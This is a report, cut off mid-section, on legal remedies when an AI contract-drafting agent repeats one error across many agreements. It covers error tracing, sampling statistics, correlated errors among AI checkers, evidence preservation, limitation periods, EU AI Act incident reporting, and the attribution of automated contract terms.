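# Legal remedies when one AI drafting error is repeated across thousands of agreements

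## How one drafting error gets into thousands of contracts

A drafting agent is an AI system that writes contract terms, with or without a person reading each document before signature. Businesses that sign many similar agreements, such as equipment leases or supply orders, have the most to gain from one. But if the agent gets a term wrong, the error may appear in hundreds or thousands of their agreements before anyone reads one closely enough to notice. Such a repeated error is an error pattern, and the agreements that contain it are the affected set. An error pattern is legally difficult to deal with because it has a single cause but affects many separate contracts, each with its own parties and history.

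An AI-drafted contract can involve four parties. The deployer is the business that uses the drafting agent to make its own contracts, and the counterparty is the person or business on the other side. The vendor sells the drafting product to the deployer, and the developer built the AI model that the product uses. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds its own drafting tool on a developer's model. It is unsettled who should be responsible when an AI-written contract harms someone. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student note in the Southern California Law Review, lists the model's designer and its user among the candidates and finds no obvious answer.

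Four areas of law are relevant to the problem. Contract law covers which promises courts enforce, what the words mean and what a party can recover when the other side breaks them. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. A mass tort is a large set of individual injury claims with a common cause, which courts manage together without merging them into one. Securities law governs what companies must tell their investors and lets investors sue when the information is false or misleading.

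### The drafting chain

A drafting agent relies on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text how a passage is likely to continue. *Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026) explains that the model writes one word at a time. At each step it computes the probability of the next word given all the words before it, then picks the most probable word or, depending on the settings, a reasonably probable one. Training ends before the deployer first uses the model, and the model does not learn from the deployer's deals, so anything specific to a transaction has to be in the text sent with the request. Models sometimes ignore or misread that text and fall back on wording that was common in training. Mik concludes that language models cannot produce contracts fit for a particular deal. That is hard to reconcile with the drafting tests described below, but the explanation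 of how models choose words does not depend on it.

The material an agent receives with a request varies by product. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes what the legal AI company Harvey gives agents in its contracting tests: the current contract, a playbook (the company's written rules on which terms it accepts and which need a manager's approval), and deal context scattered across emails and memos. A short instruction then tells the agent what to do next, such as prepare a first draft. The agent may also receive instructions that the deployer never sees, because AI products commonly attach hidden standing instructions to whatever the user types (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*).

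Many systems also limit how much the model writes from scratch. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes one that searches a company's old contracts for relevant clauses, flags problem clauses in a new document and proposes revisions. Experts make the final decision on difficult or high-stakes clauses. For financial derivatives, the system in *AI4Contracts* (2025) builds a fixed template and has the model fill in the fields, because free generation tended to produce formatting errors and invented fields. Such a template guarantees that a rent clause has a field for the interval between increases, but the model can still put the wrong word in it.

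A fault can enter at any of these points, and the entry point largely determines how far it spreads.

| Part of the chain | Example of a fault in a rent clause | Where it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The form has "quarter" in place of "year" | Every agreement made from the form |
| Standing instructions | The instruction gives a rate but no interval | Potentially every agreement that uses the instruction, including other deployers' if the vendor wrote it |
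| Retrieved clauses | An old lease with quarterly increases is in the clause library | Agreements for which the search returns that lease |
| Deal data | The field for the annual increase arrives empty | Agreements with the empty field |
| Model | A new version handles the same instruction differently | Potentially every product built on that version |

A draft can look complete even when deal data is missing. In one experiment, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gave models only a contract's title and asked what the contract provided. Their answers appeared to reflect general expectations about contracts of that type, and accuracy fell to barely above chance on an artist's contract that departed from the usual brokerage terms. A drafting agent may likewise fill an empty field with the usual market term. A deployer whose terms are unusual would then get the same plausible but wrong clause repeatedly.

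### Fixed and varying errors

A fixed error appears in every document that passes through the faulty part of the drafting chain. One example is a misprint in a template, which anyone can find by checking one document against the intended deal. A varying error appears in only some of the documents, because the model's output changes from one run to the next.

Answers vary considerably even when the request is identical. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two access routes), five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a stated requirement. All 14 deployments answered at least one request inconsistently, and 12 changed the verdict itself, for instance from "satisfied" to "not satisfied".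 Within a single day, Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests, and GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's, on 6. Gemini 3.8 Flash was consistent within each day but changed one or two verdicts overnight, which a deployer who tested for only one afternoon would have missed. The task was assessment, so these figures are not error rates for contract drafting, but the models are current and the cause of the variation is not specific to assessment.

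Part of that cause is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Suzuki removed this effect on a private server running an open model, and all 700 outputs for the repeated requests were identical. A deployer could do the same. That would make an error reproducible and so easier to investigate, but it would not make the output correct.

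Vague instructions make AI agents less consistent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks. The agents mostly took the same steps in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is identical. The values they entered at each step were less similar, at 0.69. Similarity between values was 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for clear ones. Most of the differences in values were harmless in that experiment, such as two spellings of a search term. In a contract, however, setting the value is often the main purpose of the clause, and an instruction such as "apply the usual 3% increase" leaves the agent to decide how often the increase applies.

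Real drafting requests also involve different customers and goods, and an error can depend on one of those details. *Artificial Incompetence?* reports a small experiment in which ChatGPT advised fictitious clients on a standard commercial property lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often, and to a smaller degree, when the client was an individual than when it was a company or a nonprofit. An error that depends on the type of customer will look random until someone sorts the agreements by customer type. A deployer can use statistical sampling to work out how many agreements it has to read before it can rely on what it finds.

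Errors can vary without cancelling out. Hadfield and Koh make a related point about AI agents that shop for consumers. In a large market, the agents' mistakes do not distort prices if they average out to zero and are independent of each other. The errors in an error pattern may meet neither condition, because they share a cause and may all favour one side. The losses then arrive together, and insurers find such correlated losses the hardest to cover.

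### Error rates in human and AI drafting

People make drafting errors too, at a fairly high rate by one recent count. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* covers 3,019 signed contracts that public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2005 and 2026. Carolino (2026) reported the findings on June 25 in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*. Six in ten contracts had at least one drafting issue. Of the 3,661 issues, 94 were high-risk, meaning that the mistake changed the agreement in a way substantially bad for at least one party. One loan agreement set its borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures.

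Spellbook sells AI contract review and used its own product to flag the issues, so it had an interest in a large number. No outside party checked the results, and the published method gives no rate of false alarms. The headline figure of one high-risk contract in 40 fits the share of issues that were high-risk (94 of 3,661, or 2.6%) better than the rate per 100 contracts, which is 3.1. The review may also have missed errors, because the company ran the tool in a conservative mode and counted only mistakes visible in the document itself. A review of this kind would pass a lease with a 3% increase every quarter, because the lease is internally consistent.

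The rate of high-risk issues was 15 per 100 for note purchase agreements, which lawyers often negotiate clause by clause, and 2 per 100 for licence and service agreements. This fits the idea that human errors come mostly from custom work and are scattered across documents, although human drafters also repeat errors when they copy a bad form. A drafting agent combines custom work with the volume of a printed form, because it can write new wording each time.

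AI tools had roughly caught up with lawyers on single drafts by 2025. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported a comparison by LegalBenchmarks.ai on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best AI tool 73.3%.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) reports a stress test in which four small, cheap models wrote 8,869 contract clauses from prompts that each targeted a known type of failure. Other AI models graded each clause by its worst defect, so that good style could not hide a bad term, and people reviewed about a tenth of the grades. Only 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. The second figure ranged from 12.8% for the best model to 27.9% for the worst, and was higher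 for consumer contracts (27.2%) than for contracts between businesses (22.0%). These results are of little use for predicting how the strongest models would do on a routine lease, but they are relevant to deployers who choose a small model because they have thousands of documents to produce.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's tests of legal work of all kinds, including drafting. On November 19 the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but fully completed only 27.08% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had reported a similar gap in July under a different set-up, where the best model at the time met 93.6% of requirements and fully completed 14.2% of tasks. Small error rates can produce this gap. If a document has 35 requirements and each has an independent 96.3% chance of being met, the whole document is right about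 27% of the time. An agent can therefore get nearly every term right and still leave a defect in most of a deployer's complex documents.

An agent can also introduce errors when a deployer has it update an existing form repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on general working documents, using 20 successive edits that should have returned the documents to their original state. The three best models at the time lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, through occasional severe errors that came without warning. Newer models have since replaced those three.

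None of these tests has an agent write the same agreement thousands of times to measure how often one defect recurs. A deployer would want that rate most, and for now would have to measure it on its own system.

### The absence of a decided case

As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any decided case or public incident in which an AI drafting system repeated one defect across many contracts. Such a case may well exist, because companies can settle quietly and many court rulings get no press coverage.

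The nearest reported incidents don't involve a single faulty clause in a large body of signed contracts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) covers customer-service chatbots that filled gaps with invented answers that sounded like company policy, and the businesses that had to bear the cost. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) covers lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed documents containing AI fabrications. The chatbot incidents are closer to a repeated contract error, because a business faced the consequences of words that no employee wrote.

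Any legal analysis therefore has to work by analogy. Disputes about older trading and ordering software show how courts treat a program's mistakes. Standard-form contracts show how they treat one clause that thousands of people signed, and mass redress, in which a business repays many customers for the same overcharge, shows how repair works in practice. These analogies are imperfect because older programs and printed forms generally produce fixed errors, so one ruling or one corrected form can resolve the problem in many agreements. When an error varies, someone must first establish which agreements have it.

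### The lease example

In a hypothetical case, a lessor (the deployer) uses a drafting agent to write 12,000 three-year equipment leases with its lessees (the counterparties). Rent starts at $1,000 a month and should rise by 3% a year. The agent writes the increase correctly in 10,500 leases, but writes 3% a quarter in 1,200 and omits the increase from the other 300. Both are varying errors, and together they put 1,500 leases, or one in eight, in the affected set.

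Under the correct clause, the monthly rent is $1,000 in the first year, $1,030 in the second and $1,060.90 in the third. Under the quarterly clause, the rent rises 3% every three months, starting in month four, and reaches $1,384.23 in the final quarter. The total over twelve quarters, with three payments in each, is 3 × $1,000 × (1.03¹² − 1) ÷ 0.03 = $42,576.09.

| | Correct rent (3% a year) | Rent as written (3% a quarter) | Overcharge per lease |
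|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $12,000.00 | $12,550.88 | $550.88 |
| Year 2 | $12,360.00 | $14,126.13 | $1,766.13 |
| Year 3 | $12,730.80 | $15,899.08 | $3,168.28 |
| Three years | $37,090.80 | $42,576.09 | $5,485.29 |

Across 1,200 leases, the overcharge is 1,200 × $5,485.29 = $6,582,348. Only about a tenth of it, $661,056, falls in the first year, so catching the error early would prevent most of it. The lessees are unlikely to do so, because the first incorrect bill, in month four, is for $1,030, which is only $30 too high and would have been the correct rent nine months later.

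In the 300 leases with no increase, the lessee pays $36,000 (36 × $1,000) instead of $37,090.80. The lessor loses $1,090.80 on each lease, or $327,240 in all. Those lessees have no reason to complain, so any request for a court to change their leases will come from the lessor.

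## Finding the error and counting the affected agreements

Investigating a possible error pattern takes five steps. The deployer notices a sign of the error, freezes the version of the system that wrote the contracts, preserves the logs and prompts, traces the cause, and then defines the set of affected agreements. The order matters because an early repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong, and because the deployer needs an exact description of the defect before it can search thousands of agreements for it.

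### Noticing a signal

Drafting errors usually come to light through complaints, payment anomalies, disputes and audits, which tend to reveal different errors. In the lease example, complaints could reveal the quarterly increases but not the omitted increases, which favour the lessees. The lessor will probably learn of the omissions from its own accounts, when rents that should rise in month 13 stay flat. A defect in a clause that produces no payments, such as a limit on liability, may go unnoticed until the first dispute about it.

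When an error affects many agreements, a complaint is likely even if few people check their bills. If one lessee in 500 compares the bill with the deal and complains, the chance of at least one complaint from 1,200 faulty leases is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91%. The greater danger is that customer service corrects only that bill and closes the file. To avoid this, staff can check whether a drafting agent wrote the disputed term and, if so, read a few other agreements from the same week.

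Correct invoices do not prove that the leases are correct. A lessor that bills from its deal records rather than the lease text would charge the right rent even under a faulty clause. The defect would then go unnoticed until a lessee, an auditor or a buyer of the leases read the document.

### Freezing the system and preserving its logs

Once the error appears to be real, the deployer should stop using the agent for that type of contract, since it may still be writing faulty leases. The deployer should also copy the agent's set-up before anyone corrects it, including the template, standing instructions, clause library, deal data, and the model's name and settings. Copying takes little time, and a corrected system may no longer reproduce the error.

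Most deployers reach the model through a vendor and cannot preserve the version they used themselves, so they have to ask the vendor and the developer in writing to keep it available, along with its logs and change history. The deployer's own log may not show which model answered. For example, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review of AI-written work and recorded the model requested for each review, but not the version the provider served.

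Song's audit of the experiment's 900 session records also shows why raw logs matter. It led to the exclusion of one whole run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. An opposing lawyer could raise the same doubt about a log that a deployer compiles after the complaint arrives. The strongest record is one the system wrote at the time, with the full text sent to the model, the raw response, the timestamp and the version for each lease.

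### Tracing the cause

The deployer can start by comparing faulty leases with sound ones. It sorts both groups by template, standing instructions, retrieved clauses, deal data, model version, date and type of customer, and looks for a feature that the faulty leases share. It can then replay saved requests, changing one part of the drafting chain at a time.

Replay helps because a 10% error rate can arise in two ways. The agent may have a one-in-ten chance of error on any lease, or it may err every time on a tenth of the leases, such as those for which the search returned an old lease with quarterly increases. If the deployer sends the request for one faulty lease 30 times, it should see about three faulty drafts in the first case and 30 in the second. The runs should cover several days because a hosted model's answers can change overnight, as Suzuki's tests showed.

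The same method can test a repair, but the error may remain even after a series of clean drafts. An error that occurs in 10% of drafts has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 29 runs. For an error that occurs in 1% of drafts, the deployer needs 299 runs to get the same assurance.

### Defining the affected set

The definition of affected agreements should describe the defect rather than its cause. "All leases written by version 4" would include many sound leases and miss any that an employee copied from a faulty one. A better definition for the example is "every lease under which rent rises more than once a year although the deal record provides for an annual increase". The definition needs to mention the deal record because some lessees may have agreed to quarterly increases, and their leases would contain the same words without any error.

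The definition must also cover different wordings of the same defect, such as an increase "every three months". It should include renewed and completed leases, because a lessee who has already paid the full overcharge may have the largest claim. For each lease, the deployer should record the signing date, the governing law, the exact wording, the evidence of the agreed rent and the amounts paid so far.

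### Estimating the number from a sample

A random sample is the quickest way to find out roughly how many agreements are wrong. If a share *p* of the agreements contains an error, a random sample of *n* agreements will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% are wrong, a sample of 50 will miss the error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In the lease example, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include a lease with a quarterly increase, which affects 10% of the leases. It would have a 28% chance of missing the omitted increase, which affects 2.5%.

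Suppose the lessor reads 300 leases and finds the quarterly clause in 30. The best estimate is 10%, but another 300 leases would give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, which a method produces so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for percentages, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

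where *p* is now the rate in the sample and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 300, it gives 7.1% to 13.9%, or about 850 to 1,670 of the 12,000 leases. The three-year overcharge could then be anywhere from $4.7 million to $9.2 million. That is enough to plan a response but not to settle accounts.

| Leases read | Faulty leases found | 95% range for the error rate | Leases out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
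| 50 | 0 | up to 5.8% | up to about 700 |
| 300 | 0 | up to about 1% | up to about 120 |
| 300 | 8 with no increase | 1.4% to 5.2% | about 160 to 620 |
| 300 | 30 with a quarterly increase | 7.1% to 13.9% | about 850 to 1,670 |

When a sample contains no faulty agreements, three divided by the sample size is a good approximation of the highest plausible error rate. A more precise estimate can require a large sample. The lessor would have to read about 2,700 leases to estimate a rate near 10% to within one percentage point.

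These calculations assume a random sample, which leases that drew complaints or came from a single branch office are not. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of leases. An overall error rate of 10% across 12,000 leases could mean that the error appears in 40% of the 3,000 produced by one software version and in none of the others. If the tracing suggests such a cluster, the lessor should sample each group separately. Courts have their own rules on when a sample can prove a class's claims, and no sample can identify the individual lessees who are due a refund.

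### Searching every agreement

The most dependable search for a defect that affects payments may not need AI. If the lessor bills from the lease text, a database query for rents that rise before month 13 will find every lease with quarterly increases that is at least four months old. A query for rents that are still flat in month 13 will find the leases that omit the increase. Someone has to read the text of new leases and of clauses that produce no regular payments.

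Suppose the lessor has a second AI model read all 12,000 leases for the quarterly clause. The model catches 95% of the defective leases, and 90% of its flags are correct. It finds 0.95 × 1,200 = 1,140 and misses 60. It flags 1,140 ÷ 0.9, or about 1,267 leases, of which about 127 don't have the defect. People can read the 1,267 leases and remove the false alarms. The 60 missed leases are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to open them. The overcharges on those 60 total $329,117 over three years.

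The lessor can sample the leases that the model passed, but only 60 of about 10,733 (0.56%) are bad. A sample of 300 would have a 19% chance of containing none of them. The lessor would have to read about 530 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The share of correct flags also falls when the defect is rarer. The 127 false alarms are about 1.2% of the leases without a quarterly clause. A search for the 300 omitted increases, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, would find 285 bad leases and wrongly flag about 137 others, so only about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A deployer can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing how common the defect was in the vendor's test.

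Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They planted defects in more than 7,500 versions of real contracts and asked four small models whether each document contained a discrepancy. On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 92% of the altered documents, but only about 49% of its flags were correct. About half the documents were altered, so a model that flagged everything would have done about as well. On the lease files, a checker like that would flag more than 10,000 leases without the quarterly clause. Newer and larger models should do much better, but a deployer has to test the 95% and 90% figures on its own leases before relying on them.

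### Errors that models share

A checker that runs on the drafting agent's model, or on one trained on similar text, may accept a faulty clause for the same reason that the agent wrote it, so the leases it misses may have something in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

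Later tests with stronger models found the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. By the paper's formula, three such judges provide as much information as about 1.4 independent ones (3 ÷ [1 + 2 × 0.56]).

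A correlation that high would undo most of the benefit of a second checker in the lease search. If two checkers each miss 5% of the 1,200 bad leases and their errors are independent, about 3 bad leases would get past both (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,200). With an error correlation of 0.56, the chance that both miss the same bad lease is 2.9% (0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95), and about 35 would get past both. The figure of 35 is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from a different task.

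A majority vote among models may be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. For a contract search, this is a reason to read every lease that any checker flags, not only those that most flag, and to accept the extra false alarms.

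Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of AI judge. People appear to err more independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

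A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. In Song's experiment, 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

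Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both recommend testing AI judges against answers that people have verified. The lessor already has some, because its staff checked a sample of 300 leases by hand and found 30 bad ones. It should run the checker on those 300 before searching the rest, although the test would be rough. If the checker finds 28 of the 30, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 79% to 98%, so it could miss as many as 250 of the 1,200 bad leases.

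### Evidence and privilege

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Under *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision of a federal court in New York, it must then suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to keep relevant material. One complaint about a $30 overcharge may not create that duty, but a sample that points to more than a thousand faulty leases almost certainly does. Practice Direction 57AD imposes a similar duty in England's Business and Property Courts, including on those who know they may become a party to a case.

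Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic evidence that a party loses because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If nothing can replace the evidence and the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. The most severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. AI logs are especially easy to lose because many services delete them automatically. In May 2025, in copyright suits by news publishers and authors, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

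Privilege allows a party to withhold certain communications with its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what employees told the company's lawyers so that the company could get legal advice. Privilege covers the communications but not the underlying facts. A deployer therefore cannot shield its leases, prompts and logs by having lawyers run the investigation, although the lawyers' analysis will usually be privileged.

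It is less clear whether technical reports can be kept from opponents. A separate US rule protects work product, which is material a party prepares because it expects litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuits. The same reasoning could apply to a report on a repeated drafting error, since the deployer needs one to repair its system whether or not anyone sues. The deployer can commission one report for the repair, on the assumption that opponents will read it, and a separate one for its lawyers. English law similarly protects a technical report only if litigation was its dominant purpose.

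### Limitation periods

A limitation period is the time within which a party must sue, and parties often dispute when it starts. Section 2A-506 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows four years to sue for a default under a lease of goods. The period starts when the default occurs or when the injured party discovers, or should have discovered, the act behind the default, whichever is later. A lessor could argue that a lessee should have discovered the quarterly clause in month four, when the first increase arrived. The original lease can shorten the period to as little as one year.

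Claims about the wording itself may follow other rules. A lessor that asks a New York court to correct the 300 leases with no increase must base its claim on mistake. New York allows six years for such a claim, generally from the date of the mistake, which here is the date the lease was signed. The six years run even if nobody has noticed the error.

In England, the Limitation Act 1980 gives a claimant six years from a breach of contract to sue. For claims for relief from the consequences of a mistake, section 32 delays the start of the limitation period until the claimant discovers the mistake or could have done so with reasonable diligence. It also delays the start when the defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact. In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied the concealment rule to a lender that had not told a borrower that more than 95% of the price of an insurance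 policy was commission. A lessor that confirms an error pattern and doesn't disclose it risks the same result. US courts can also extend the time to sue for fraudulent concealment. Telling the lessees promptly helps establish when the limitation period starts. A publicly listed deployer also has to consider what to tell its investors.

The deployer's own claim against the vendor may expire first. If a court treats the drafting product as goods, the four-year period for suing under section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code generally starts on delivery, whether or not the buyer knows of the defect. The deployer can ask the vendor for a tolling agreement, which pauses that period while the two sides investigate.

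### Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). They can send an incomplete report first. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. For a drafting product, this will usually be the vendor, or the deployer if it built its own.

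An ordinary lease-drafting agent would probably not be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and education, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that they include assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons. A leasing system that scores individual applicants and writes their contracts could fall under the Act because of the scoring.

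The next test is whether the error is a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction broadly enough to cover an agent that writes "quarter" instead of "year". But the malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

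Property harm is the closest fit for an overcharge. Each lessee pays 14.8% more than the agreed rent under the quarterly clause, and the draft says that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm. However, its specific test for property is whether damage leaves a thing unfit for its intended use, with a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a damaged machine, but an overcharged lessee still has working equipment. The fundamental-rights category would fit better if the agent gave worse terms to people of a particular ethnicity or gender, since the draft's examples include discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring. Under the draft, the rent error alone would most likely not be a serious incident.

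The number of agreements does not change this. The Act sets a two-day limit for reporting a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. A drafting error repeated across consumer contracts resembles this, but under the draft the provider has to report it only if it also qualifies as a serious incident.

The dates changed in July 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The reporting duty in Article 73 is not delayed, so it formally applies already. But the delayed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so until they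 apply, the duty appears to cover few systems, if any. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared after the July changes.

Many existing products may escape the high-risk rules for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 falls under those rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model while the design stays unchanged. A vendor that replaces the underlying AI model might lose the exemption. Under the amendments, if one company or group makes both the AI model and the high-risk system, the provider generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

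Where Article 73 does apply, the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. Complying is easier if the provider copies the system first.

### Voluntary incident databases

Voluntary databases use wider definitions than Article 73. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission's draft quotes, calls an event an AI incident if it leads to harm to property or communities, and an AI hazard if it could cause harm. It has a separate category for serious incidents. Overcharging 1,200 lessees could plausibly be an incident under these definitions, and a faulty clause that the lessor caught before the first bill could be a hazard.

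Coverage depends on publicity, however. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news reports, and the separate AI Incident Database accepts public submissions that cite published reports. They would include a drafting error that led to a lawsuit or a regulator's announcement, but not one that a deployer repaired privately. An entry based on a news story would also rarely give the exact clause, the model version or the number of agreements. Another deployer using the same vendor's product would need those details to check its own contracts.

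## Deciding whether a term written by an automated system binds the parties

A lessor that has found its 1,500 faulty leases still has to work out what each one requires. If nobody at the lessor read the rent clause before signature, either side might argue that the lessor never agreed to it. Rules of attribution settle that argument by determining whose act the system's output is. Other rules, mostly about mistake, then determine whether a party can escape a term attributed to it.

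### Attribution under the UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has an attribution rule that covers AI systems. A model law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. No country appears to have enacted this one. UNCITRAL's status table of 26 May 2025 covers 11 other model laws and has no column for it. But businesses can already write its rules into their contracts.

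The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide to the text that human oversight does not take a system outside this definition, so a drafting agent would still qualify if staff checked some of its drafts. The definition also includes systems whose output varies between runs. The rules matter less where a manager reads and signs every lease, because the signature alone then makes the text the lessor's.

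Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed the system's actions. Because the rule is limited to that "sole ground", a court can still strike out the quarterly clause for another reason, such as a breach of consumer law.

Article 7 then attributes the output to a person. If the parties have agreed on an attribution procedure, that procedure applies. Otherwise the output is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that can help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the result. In the lease example, all of these point to the lessor, which chose the agent, supplied the deal data and collects the rent. The vendor may run the software but does not use it to lease equipment. Article 7 does not affect any claim the lessor has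 against the vendor.

Under Article 7, an output can be attributed to the user even if the user did not know what the system did in that case. Nor can the user argue that the output was too unexpected to be its own. The lessor therefore cannot disown the quarterly clause by showing that it told the agent to write an annual one. But Article 7 determines only whose act the clause is and leaves the legal consequences to other law.

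Germany, the United Arab Emirates and England all tend to hold businesses to contracts made by the automated systems they use, but on different legal grounds. Kern (2026) reports in *From Code to Consent* that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats AI as its user's tool. On that view, a business that uses an AI system shows a general intention to be bound by the contracts the system makes. The United Arab Emirates gives trading technologies legal capacity by statute but holds the business owner accountable for what they do. In England, the High Court decided in *Software Solutions Partners* (2007) that insurers were bound by policies that shared software had issued for them, even while they were unaware of the policies.

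A lessor with customers abroad may still face differences between countries' laws. Kern warns that a party to a cross-border contract can rely on its own country's law to deny that it agreed to anything. But the EU rule Kern cites, Article 10(2) of the Rome I Regulation, allows this only if it would be unreasonable to judge the party's conduct by the law governing the contract.

### The US electronic transactions rules

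Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, and New York has its own statute. UETA applies to leases of goods when the parties have agreed to deal electronically. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, which is the more likely case when a lessee signs online. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

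UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. They also allow courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if programs come to act autonomously. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, which determines what a lease means and whether a mistake affects it.

Section 10 deals with errors, but it covers only those that occur when one party transmits a record to the other. It has two specific rules:

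- If the parties agreed to use a security procedure that would have caught the error, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the error.
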